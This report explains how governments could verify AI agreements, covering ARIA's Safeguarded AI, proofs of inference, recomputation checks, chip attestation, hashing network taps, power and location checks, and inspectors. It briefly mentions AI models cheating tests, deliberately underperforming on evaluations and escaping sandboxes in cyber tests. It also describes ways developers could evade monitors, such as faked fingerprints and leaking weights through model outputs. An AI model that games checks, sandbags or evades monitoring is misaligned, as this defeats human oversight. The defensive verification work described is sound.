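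In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for specialised AI went to the mathematical tools that general models could use.

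ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for physical systems and moved most of the applied work to cybersecurity. According to the programme's public page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because fast progress had disproved an early hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. Dalrymple moved to an advisory role and Ammann took over. In the May 2026 plan, Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and redirects the programme towards making society more resilient.

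The programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. Its eight newest projects, together worth £22 million, test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware in real use are secure. They include work on containing AI agents and on the code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA's reasons were the speed of AI progress and the politics of gatekeepers, so this does not show that guaranteed safe AI is mathematically impossible. But governments should not expect this programme to produce a proof that a general-purpose model is safe.

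### When AI writes the proofs

Formal verification of ordinary software is much older than the competition for neural networks, but it has stayed rare because it takes so much work. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines took about 27 person-years to verify, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year. The results can be very good, though. Between 2012 and 2017, a US military research programme built verified flight-control software, some of it for a crewed helicopter, and expert attackers could not break it.

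AI is now reducing the work needed to prove that code is correct. In a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code with a valid proof for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third. Models have improved a great deal since. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in the proof language Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

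Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, because a small program, the kernel, checks every step. Dalrymple points out in the ARIA interview that an AI will find it much harder to cheat the kernel than to cheat a set of tests. Such proofs are unusually attractive as evidence between governments because each side can check the same proof on its own computers, even if the other side's AI wrote it.

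People still have to read the specification. The property proved for zlib is the right one for somebody storing files, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. The property also doesn't cover malformed files constructed by an attacker. If an AI writes both the specification and the proof, reading the specification becomes the most important human check.

AI has also made it easier to build programs that verify neural networks. Two researchers used Anthropic's Claude Code to build vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months. It settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no wrong answers for it.

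Making proofs easier to produce still helps far more with software than with a model's behaviour. A programmer can often specify what software must do in a few lines, for example that it sends nothing to an outside network, and can rewrite the code if the proof fails. A trained network has no readable structure to build a proof on, and changing it usually means more training. For many claims about harm, nobody has written down a statement to prove, and where somebody has, the statement may be false. For example, if some strange prompt makes a model give dangerous instructions, no AI can prove that no prompt does, however good it is at mathematics.

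The data centre example depends on a lot of ordinary software, including the program that computes the commitment to the weights. The software may also include an inspection program that both sides have agreed will output a single answer. A proof that the output reveals nothing beyond that answer would give the company a strong reason to allow the program access to its weights.

The sandbox in which evaluators test a model is another candidate for proof. But a verified sandbox would not by itself have prevented the recent incidents in cyber tests, because the people running those tests had given the models internet access, by mistake or on purpose. A useful proof would have to cover the sandbox's configuration as well as its code, and someone would still have to decide what the model may access.

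Any such proof applies to one exact program or network. As Ammann notes, a party that didn't produce the proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system actually in use. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, can help by showing that a company carried out a stated computation correctly, but they don't show that the model is safe.

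## How can a developer show which model it ran or trained without revealing it?

Suppose the company in the running example passed the agreed tests in March and now answers ten million requests a day. Another government wants to know whether the answers still come from the tested weights. The company can keep a record of its work that it cannot later alter and let the verifier check random entries, without handing over the weights.

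### A record that the company cannot rewrite

The check has four steps:

1. Before the tests, the company gives the verifier a commitment to the weights, and the evaluators test those weights.
2. Once the model is in use, the company records every request. Each entry holds the input, the output and whatever else someone would need to repeat the computation, such as the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
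3. Every day the company sends the verifier a commitment to that day's record. The record itself stays in the data centre.
4. The verifier then picks entries at random, and the company has to show that the committed weights produced each one.

The company can represent the whole record with a single short code by using a structure called a Merkle tree. It computes a code for each entry, then a code for each pair of codes, and continues until only one is left. To reveal one of ten million entries while keeping the rest secret, it supplies that entry and the 24 other codes needed to recompute the final one.

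The verifier must choose entries after the company has committed, and in a way the company cannot predict. Otherwise the company could make sure the chosen entries were genuine and falsify the rest.

If 1 per cent of the record's entries are false, a verifier who checks 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. This holds whether the record has a hundred thousand entries or ten million.

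Rare cheating is much harder to find. If 0.1 per cent of the entries are false, a day's 300 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of finding one, though ten days of checks raise the chance to 95 per cent. If the company sends one request in a million to an untested model, the verifier would need about 27 years to reach the same 95 per cent. Random checks are therefore good at catching a company that has replaced its model for everybody, but not one that reserves a dangerous model for a few customers.

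However, checks can deter cheating even if they aren't certain to detect it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on agreements between rival states, assumes that a cheating government wants to stay hidden. Such a government has to keep evading every check, and will cheat only if the gain is worth the risk of exposure.

The verifier still needs a way to check an entry without having the weights. The company can either supply a cryptographic proof or repeat the computation somewhere both sides trust.

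### Proving a computation without showing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof of inference lets a developer prove a statement such as "There are weights that match this commitment, and running them on this input with this seed gives this output." The verifier learns that the statement is true but nothing more about the weights or the values inside the model.

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a simple way to check the result without repeating the work. Suppose a server returns *C* as the product of *A* and *B*, each with 5,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication by the ordinary method takes 125 billion multiplications of individual numbers. A checker can instead pick a random list of 5,000 numbers, *r*, and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*, which takes 75 million. If *C* is correct, the two always agree. Proof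 systems replace every number with its remainder after division by a large prime. With a prime of about two billion, a wrong *C* would pass only about once in two billion tries.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the prover commits to the matrices without showing them to the verifier, then answers random challenges about the committed numbers. The prover adds random masks so that the answers reveal nothing else. For steps that aren't multiplications, the prover typically shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

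These proofs used to be impractical. In 2024, the system zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference by a model with 13 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 handle larger models: Anthropic's FlashProve and the system Solberg (2026) presents in *Sable*. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a possible tool for verifying limits on the pace of AI. In the table, FlashProve's relative cost comes from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and its other figures come from Solberg, who built the competing system.

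| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with running the model | 70–95 times | 41–50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 106–477 MiB |
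| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

(A token is a word or part of a word, and language models write one token at a time.)

Proving an answer takes 70 to 95 times as much computation as producing it, so proving every answer would be impractical for a service with ten million requests a day. Random sampling makes these proofs practical, because proving 300 answers of average length would add less than 0.3 per cent to the day's computation.

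The difference in secrecy matters more. Solberg estimates that a system like Sable, which hides nothing, would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs. At 300 proofs a day, that would take 67 days. Solberg therefore recommends Sable only for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights and can serve up to 688,127 batches of proofs, enough for more than six years at 300 batches a day.

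FlashProve has a different weakness, because by default its proofs check only the token that the model ranks as most likely to come next. Two models often rank the same token first, so a false entry can pass. If the substitute model did so half the time, the verifier would need 600 checks instead of 300. FlashProve can check every token of a reply, but only against a looser standard.

Both systems also require the developer to convert the model first, because ordinary models round their results at each step and these proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic. The proof therefore covers a slightly different model from the one companies run today. Sable's version of one model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86 per cent of positions. Converted versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. That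 is probably good enough for a commercial product, but the proof is only useful if the company serves the converted version. The evaluators should test that version too, because small changes in a model can affect its safeguards.

Some methods take less computation but give up some certainty or secrecy. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes proofs for randomly chosen layers of a model instead of all of them, and reports a single run on a model with 70 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the verifier follows a random path from the output back to the input, checking one unit per layer. This cuts the prover's work from minutes to milliseconds. But the developer has to reveal the values and weights along the path, and the evidence that a cheat cannot forge them comes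 from experiments, not from a mathematical proof.

### Proving the test result as well

The company may also want to prove its score in the March tests without giving the evaluators its weights. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a method in which the company commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test texts, and the company proves what the committed model scored on them. If the company uses the same commitment for its daily records, the verifier can connect the tested model to the running one without seeing the weights.

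Liang and colleagues estimate that the proving time for 512 tokens of text is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate benchmarks for the main operations, so nobody has yet shown that a complete proof runs as fast.

The method also requires the auditor to send the test texts to the company, so it suits only tests that are safe to reveal and that the auditor doesn't need to reuse. It can't detect whether a model hid its abilities, since a deliberately low score is still the score the committed model produced.

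### Repeating the computation

Recomputation needs less mathematics than zero-knowledge proofs. Someone reruns the committed weights on the recorded input and compares the result with the original output. This requires access to the weights, so to keep them secret it would have to happen in an isolated environment that releases only the agreed answer. The working draft makes recomputation its main plan and keeps zero-knowledge proofs in reserve until they mature.

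Rerunning the same model on the same input doesn't always give the same output. Chips round their results, so the order of addition matters. For example, if a calculator keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101. The order on a real chip depends on its type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choices switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

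In DiFR, the verifier gives the model the recorded input and output together and checks which token the model would have picked next at each position. If the model generated the answer again instead, one different token could change everything after it and affect the rest of the comparison. Checking the recorded output is also faster, because the chips can process all the positions at once.

To pick a token, a model gives every candidate a score. The software adds a random number to each score and takes the candidate with the highest total. A verifier that knows the seed can reproduce the random numbers. Suppose "river" has a total of 7.31 and "lake" has 7.29. If the recorded token is "lake", the gap is only 0.02, and rounding could explain it. If the recorded token had a total of 4.1, the gap of more than 3 would be suspicious. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of honest tokens had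 a gap of zero.

To set the tolerance, the verifier collects honest runs on several kinds of chip and software and averages the gaps over batches of tokens. It then sets the alarm threshold just high enough that no more than, say, 1 per cent of honest batches trigger it.

Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models and deliberately introduced faults. Their scores for the most difficult model, which has 30 billion parameters, correspond to roughly the following detection rates when false alarms stay at or below 1 per cent:

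| Change to the model or its settings | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | Over 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits each | 59% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model's working memory compressed to 8 bits | 8% | 18% | 44% | 86% | 100% |
| Slightly more random choices | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

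The worrying result in the last row is partly due to the wide tolerance needed for different chips. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, DiFR caught even this change within a few thousand tokens. Governments that want sensitive checks should therefore agree on a short list of permitted setups. In the experiments, one legitimate software package produced gaps about as large as those from compressing the working memory, so a company that insisted on using it could cheat more easily without being caught.

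These results are encouraging for the running example, since a completely different model should be easier to detect than a compressed copy. But the faults did not include fine-tuning, a short period of further training that can remove a model's safeguards while leaving most of its answers unchanged. A cryptographic proof would detect fine-tuning, because weights that have been changed in any way no longer match the commitment.

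If the verifier judges 300 entries a day separately, each with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it will also accuse an honest company about three times a day. Pooling all 300 entries into one batch would cut this to about once every hundred days, but three false entries might then change the average too little to be detected. The verifier could instead set a much stricter alarm threshold for each entry. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 would mean about one false alarm a year, but someone would first have to measure how many real substitutions that threshold misses.

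A mismatch can occur without cheating. Karvonen and colleagues also tested five companies that served the same openly available model. Two looked roughly as advertised, while the other three differed more from the reference. The researchers found that two of those three used an older format for the instructions around the user's message, which probably explained much of the difference. Governments should therefore agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch.

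### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

In a more sensitive version of DiFR, the company saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's activations during the run, and the verifier compares it with the fingerprint from a rerun. This version caught the 4-bit compression about 97 per cent of the time from two tokens and every time from four, with false alarms again at or below 1 per cent. *TOPLOC*, an earlier fingerprint method, made no mistakes in its developers' tests, but Karvonen and colleagues report that it fails to detect minor changes such as compression.

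Fingerprints don't prove which model wrote an answer. A developer could write the answer with a secret model, run the finished text through the tested model, and record the fingerprints from that second run, which would match perfectly. A company that wants to save money has no reason to do this, because it would still have to pay to run the tested model, but a government hiding a dangerous model might accept the expense. The verifier should therefore check the choice of tokens against a seed that the developer did not choose, and use fingerprints only as an additional check.

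Verifiers can also eliminate the tolerance. With special software and identical chips, reruns can match bit for bit, so the verifier only has to check whether the results are equal. This setup runs somewhat slower and allows much less freedom in choosing equipment.

### Why training is harder to prove

A company might claim that it trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing power, or without certain virology data. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a system for checking such claims about training. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, developers would keep records showing how training had produced those weights, and authorities would track chips so that nobody could build up a secret stock. An inspector could rerun the training between two saved versions and compare the result with the later one.

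In each training step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, works out how to change the weights to reduce the errors, and updates them. A large run may repeat this a million times. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) quotes Shavit's judgment that cryptographic methods could not efficiently handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models".

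Published proving times support that judgment. Liang and colleagues cite a system called Kaizen, which needs 882 seconds to prove one training step for a network with ten million parameters. At that speed, proving a million steps would take 28 years, and a trillion-parameter model is about 100,000 times larger than that network.

Training steps also depend on each other, whereas a verifier can check one of yesterday's answers without looking at any other. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so small rounding differences carry over. The company can save the weights often so that the verifier can start from any step, but a single copy of a model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes.

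Random checks are less reassuring for training too. A hundred harmful steps in a million might be enough to plant a hidden behaviour, and checking 300 steps at random would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding any of them.

A developer may also want to keep its training data secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto (2026)* describes ZKAudit, a system in which the developer commits to the data and the final weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later ask questions about the hidden material, such as whether it contains any document from a list. The developer can prove the exact answer, but could still have included a paraphrase of a listed document.

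Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues nevertheless think proofs for the largest training runs are possible. In their design, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure before the run. During the run, the chips compute codes for selected intermediate values at every step. The auditor later picks steps at random, and the developer repeats them and proves that parts of the calculation match the codes. Unlike Sable and FlashProve, the design covers the rounded arithmetic that chips perform, so the developer doesn't have to convert the model.

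The codes alone wouldn't be enough, because a developer could invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. The design therefore also needs an independent device that observes the traffic between computers during training.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run. They cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that existing methods would multiply the cost by about 500,000. The 2 to 10 per cent estimate excludes the cost of producing the proofs, and nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues hope to have a deployable prototype in about three years, but list thirteen unsolved problems.

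The design also doesn't yet cover models that use only part of their weights for each token, reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), or runs spread over several data centres, all of which matter for advanced AI today. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) places cryptographic proof of training among the least mature mechanisms a treaty would need. For now, governments would do better to plan on rerunning saved stretches of training with inspectors present.

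### Work that never enters the record

All these methods can show that a company did its declared work as declared, but not that it declared all its work. If the company runs an untested model on another rack and leaves it out of the record, every entry the verifier checks will still be genuine.

Customers could find some omissions from the day's record if the company gave each of them a receipt to check that their request is in it. A verifier could pose as a customer and do the same. But nobody outside the company receives a receipt when its staff use a secret model or when it trains a new one.

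A developer could also account for its chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day. If the recorded work and the known idle time add up to 228,000, the verifier can ask what happened to the other 12,000.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each AI company keep a database of this kind for all its computing. Dean and Larsen do not think logging alone is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even when companies try hard to cheat. For a company with 100,000 chips, that is still the computing of 6,000 chips. The verifier also needs a source other than the company for the number of chips and how busy they have been.

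## How can outsiders check what a data centre is computing?

The company can leave work out of its record if its own software controls what is logged. The verifier therefore needs evidence from a source the company can't secretly change, such as a feature built into the chips, a device on the cables, or a person who knows what the data centre is doing.

The company owns the building, so it can always cut a cable or smash a device. Ansari argues that the equipment only has to make such interference visible, which is also the standard nuclear inspectors use. A seal on a container doesn't stop anyone from opening it, but a broken seal gives the inspectors a reason to ask questions.

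### Six layers and their weak points

Baker and colleagues sort the possible evidence into six layers. They think any one layer could be enough to check compliance with an agreement if governments developed it fully.

| Layer | What it could catch | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Software or a model that differs from the declared one | A flaw or a backdoor in the chip |
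| Network taps | Data that no declared work explains | A route for data that avoids the tap |
| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the declared work needs | Poor estimates of what the declared work needs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything an insider knows about | A few loyal insiders |
| Interviews with staff | Stories that don't fit together | Staff who lie well |
| National intelligence | Any violation, including a hidden data centre | Evidence that other governments can't check |

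Someone with enough money, skill and time can probably defeat any one of these layers, so the value of having six depends on whether they fail independently. If each layer misses a given violation half the time and the misses are independent, all six miss it about 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5^6).

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some of them share weak points. The taps and the sensors both need a secure cluster of computers to analyse their data, and a flaw in that cluster could disable both. A secret project with a handful of loyal staff could escape whistleblowing, interviews and perhaps intelligence work. If the two kinds of device always fail together, and the three layers that rely on people do too, there are only three independent checks. The chance of missing the violation is then 12.5 per cent, about eight times higher than if all the layers were independent.

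A backdoor in a chip doesn't make engineers less likely to report violations, so verification devices and whistleblower programmes probably fail independently. A government that already has one good device may therefore gain more from a whistleblower programme than from another device.

### What a chip can report about itself

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about the software it is running. The manufacturer burns a secret key into each chip. When the chip starts, it checks that its basic software carries the manufacturer's signature. It then produces a report with codes that identify the software it has loaded and signs the report with its key. The verifier checks the signature and compares the codes with those of the approved software.

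In the running example, the approved software could be a program that loads the weights, computes their commitment and answers requests only if the result matches the one from March. A valid report would then connect the chip to the tested model without revealing the weights. This layer gives more direct evidence than any other of what a chip is doing.

Cloud companies already use some of this technology to assure customers that nobody else, including the computer's owner, can read their data. NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, built it into its H100. But Ansari notes that the H100's protections don't cover physical attacks on the chip, and that they didn't yet extend to work spread over several chips, which large models need. NVIDIA had said a later generation would protect such work too.

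Between governments, the harder problem is trusting the chip manufacturer. An American verifier would have to believe reports from Chinese chips, and vice versa. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. An inspector could take apart a random sample, but that wouldn't directly show what is inside the remaining chips.

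Chips could include new features designed for verification, such as a tamper-resistant counter of the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters, but they are meant to help programmers find faults, and the chip's basic software can access them. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would take 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant version, and that it would take another four years to become common enough to matter.

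### Recording everything that enters or leaves

Governments can monitor a data centre's cables instead of relying on its AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit between a data centre and the outside world. All input and output (I/O) would have to pass through it. For each group of messages, the device would send the verifier a hash, a short code like the commitments described earlier, while the company would keep the messages themselves.

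The verifier can later pick any hash and challenge the company to explain it. The company must then send the original data to a secure facility, which confirms that the data produces the same hash and reruns the declared model to see whether it gives the recorded answer. If an untested model on another rack has been answering customers, the verifier will have hashes of its answers, and rerunning the declared model won't reproduce those answers. The company can no longer hide this by leaving the answers out of its log.

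The device does three things to an outgoing answer:

1. It cleans the addressing information. Network messages contain fields that the sender may fill in freely, and these could hide a second message. Even one spare bit per connection would carry about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. The device overwrites such fields with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still arrive at the right place.
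2. It holds the messages briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between them could also carry information.
3. It computes the hash of the content and sends it to the verifier along a separate optical fibre.

If one side chose the random numbers alone, it could use them to send hidden messages too, so the two sides have to generate them together. Each side commits to a string of random bits before seeing the other's. Once both strings are revealed, the device compares them bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its bits at random, so neither side can control it alone.

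The design also avoids any processor that both sides have to trust. It uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre and send part of it down a second fibre, so each side can have a copy of the signal. The company can use its copy to check that the verifier receives only hashes, and the verifier can use its own to check that the company's equipment hasn't altered them. A splitter runs no software, so there is much less to tamper with than in a chip.

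A hash keeps a long message secret but not a very short one. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues consider an attacker with a specialised chip that computes 5.2 × 10^20 hashes a month. If about 1,000 tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there are 1,000^*n* plausible sequences of *n* tokens. In a month the chip could try every plausible sequence of six tokens and about half of those of seven. Cankaya and colleagues suggest using ten tokens per message, and trying every plausible sequence of that length would take the chip about 160 million years.

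Nobody has built the complete device, so its costs are estimates. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small amount for parts. For a site with 100,000 chips that together write 200 million tokens a second, they calculate that the most wasteful format, which sends every token in its own 200-byte package, would send out 40 gigabytes a second. Storing a year's record would take about €22.5 million worth of hard disks, which they estimate is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Better formats could cut the storage by several orders of magnitude.

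Their software simulation handled only 39 megabits a second, and that site would need about 8,000 times as much. But other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at 100 gigabits a second, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of comparable taps to monitor trades. So processing speed is probably not the main obstacle.

A more serious problem is that some information can still get out, and the largest leak is through the model's own answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token can carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information as long as reruns have to tolerate small rounding differences. At that rate, 200,000 chips working at full speed could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to move a one-terabyte model out of the building in under three days. Reruns that match bit for bit would prevent most of this leakage, which is a strong reason for governments to insist on them.

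Even then, a company could send out a little information through what look like hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the rate at roughly 1,000 bits a day. Sending out a one-terabyte model this way would take more than 20 million years, but a page of text would take only about two weeks. So the device is much better at stopping a company from sending out a secretly trained model than at stopping it from sending out a secret research finding.

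The design also depends on data having no other way out of the building, such as an unrecorded cable or a hidden radio, and inspectors would have to check for these. It doesn't limit what information goes in or prevent secret work inside. Taps on the cables between the chips could monitor that work more directly, and Cankaya and colleagues plan to describe them separately.

### Measuring power and location

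All computing uses electricity, including work that a company leaves out of its log, so a verifier can use a power meter to check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. The meter can't show which model is running.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that use about a kilowatt each, or 10 megawatts in total. The declared work should need 9.4 megawatts, but the meter shows 10. The difference could mean that 600 chips are running something undeclared, or that the estimate was 6 per cent too low. Better meters won't show which is true, because the uncertainty is in the estimate. Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use as an unsolved research problem.

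Software can also try to recognise AI training from power, network and chip measurements. Ansari cites a system that did so with 95 per cent accuracy, but only in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings alone would wrongly suggest training. Until someone measures that, a government would be unwise to accuse another based only on such readings.

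Chips can help to prove where they are. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a random question, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

*d* ≤ 300*t*/2 = 150*t*

No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within two milliseconds means the chip is no more than 300 kilometres away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, so the limit is usually nearer 200 kilometres. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the chip may be far away or the network may be busy.

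*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that location checks on exported chips would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Engineers have built a rough prototype for the H100, and NVIDIA is developing its own version. Demand for the checks comes from American export controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips out of China. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require them.

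The method only works once the chips are installed and connected to a network, so it can't track them in a warehouse or on a ship. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest random recalls to check, without a site visit, that installed chips are still where they should be. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. An importer that wants to keep buying American chips might accept this, but a rival government seems unlikely to.

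In the running example, a location check could confirm that the declared chips are in roughly the right place, but not what they are computing.

### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can already visit a site without any new technology. They compare serial numbers with a list, look for unrecorded cables, and check that seals and meters are intact. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but expensive and intrusive. Video inspection costs less, but they worry that AI could now generate convincing live video of a data centre that doesn't exist. To counter this, they propose that inspectors give unpredictable instructions, such as opening a certain rack or holding up a code.

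An inspector who only looks at the equipment can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme included placing non-working replicas with copied serial numbers where the real servers should have been. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the machines work, and a signed attestation from a running chip would be stronger evidence. Inspection and attestation cover some of each other's weaknesses, because the attestation shows that the chip is running and the inspector can see whether anyone has opened its casing.

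*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) collects precedents for more intrusive inspection. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff. It also lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse. But no state has ever used that power, so it may be less useful in practice than it seems.

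Insiders can report things that no device would record, such as an order to leave a project undocumented. Scher suggests rewarding them through a programme like the US financial regulator's, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to people who report on their own government, and to their whole families.

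A violation is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 200 people know and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. If only ten people know, it is less than 10 per cent. These figures assume that the insiders decide independently, and a government that selects them for loyalty will be better able to keep a violation secret. Harack and colleagues therefore wouldn't rely mainly on personnel-based methods in an agreement, though they value how quickly governments could set them up.

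People are also important for finding data centres that nobody declared, because a meter or tap can only monitor a building where someone has installed it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how well different forms of verification work as violations require less computing power. (A GPU is the type of chip most often used for AI.) It concludes that governments can still monitor declared sites and track new chips, but that the search for hidden sites fails.

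Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI has used public sources and satellite images to locate large sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but this doesn't tell a verifier where the chips are.

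Some violations need very little hardware. About half of the new techniques behind two well-known models needed less computing power than eight H100s provide, according to research that Scher cites. No known method would reliably find every cluster that small. Agreements that limit large training runs are therefore much easier to verify than agreements that restrict research.

### A data centre that neither side controls

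Several of these methods produce hashes or samples that someone must check against the real weights and data without either side seeing the other's secrets. Harack and colleagues propose that the governments jointly build, inspect and guard a separate data centre for these checks.

The proposal has two parts. Ordinary AI data centres would contain verification hardware with a single narrow purpose, to produce commitments about the computing done there. The shared data centre would then check the material behind those commitments. In the running example, it would work like this:

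1. The company sends its encrypted weights to the shared data centre, which checks them against the commitment.
2. The verifier sends its secret tests, also encrypted.
3. The shared data centre runs the tests on the weights and releases only the results that both sides have agreed to share.
4. Once the model is in use, the verifier picks hashes from the company's site. The company sends the data behind them, and the shared data centre reruns the model.

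The same building handles both the original tests and the later checks on the running model.

The commitments could come from the attestation features in AI chips or from special networking hardware like the device that Cankaya and colleagues designed. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments might use both at once, since a flaw in the chips wouldn't necessarily affect the network devices. They expect the networking hardware to be quicker to develop, perhaps needing only several months of focused work. Unlike an AI chip, which has to be among the fastest in the world to be worth buying, a device that computes hashes can use older and simpler chips, which the two sides could manufacture together or examine more easily.

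Harack and colleagues think this system could make rules for data centres verifiable within a few years if governments make a serious effort. They base this view on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites and that armies will use AI for secret work. They also say many questions remain about how hard and expensive the network approach would be at scale.

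The shared data centre is the riskiest part of the plan, because it would bring together the weights of leading models and the tests for their most dangerous abilities. A spy who broke in could gain more than they would from breaking into any single company. The governments would also have to agree on where to put it and what happens to its contents if one of them withdraws. A small shared cluster that handles only samples would be a more sensible start than a large one that holds every model permanently.

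### What governments could use now

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, but doesn't include network taps or a shared data centre. The table places those two based on what their designers have reported. The entry for personnel-based methods follows Baker and colleagues. The entry for chip location also draws on Avellar and Grunewald, who cover methods that could be in place within about a year.

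| Method | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Now | Needs many inspectors and isn't continuous |
| Power metering of a whole site | Now | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Now | Nobody knows how well they would work |
| Chip location by response time | About a year | Needs new chip software and a network of servers |
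| Attestation, building on commercial products | Near term | Designed for cloud customers, not inspectors |
| Attestation that withstands a government | Needs research | Physical attacks and backdoors from the factory |
| Gateway that hashes all traffic | Needs a working device | Leaks through model outputs, and no hostile testing yet |
| Shared data centre | Needs research | Security, location and control |
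| Tamper-resistant counters in chips | Needs research | Years of development, then years to spread |
| Training runs that need several governments' keys | Speculative | No prototype |

A method marked "Now" already exists, but it may not convince a rival. Power metering is ready because data centres already have meters, but it would be weak evidence that a particular model is running. The methods in the table that could show this directly still need work before governments could rely on them to check each other.

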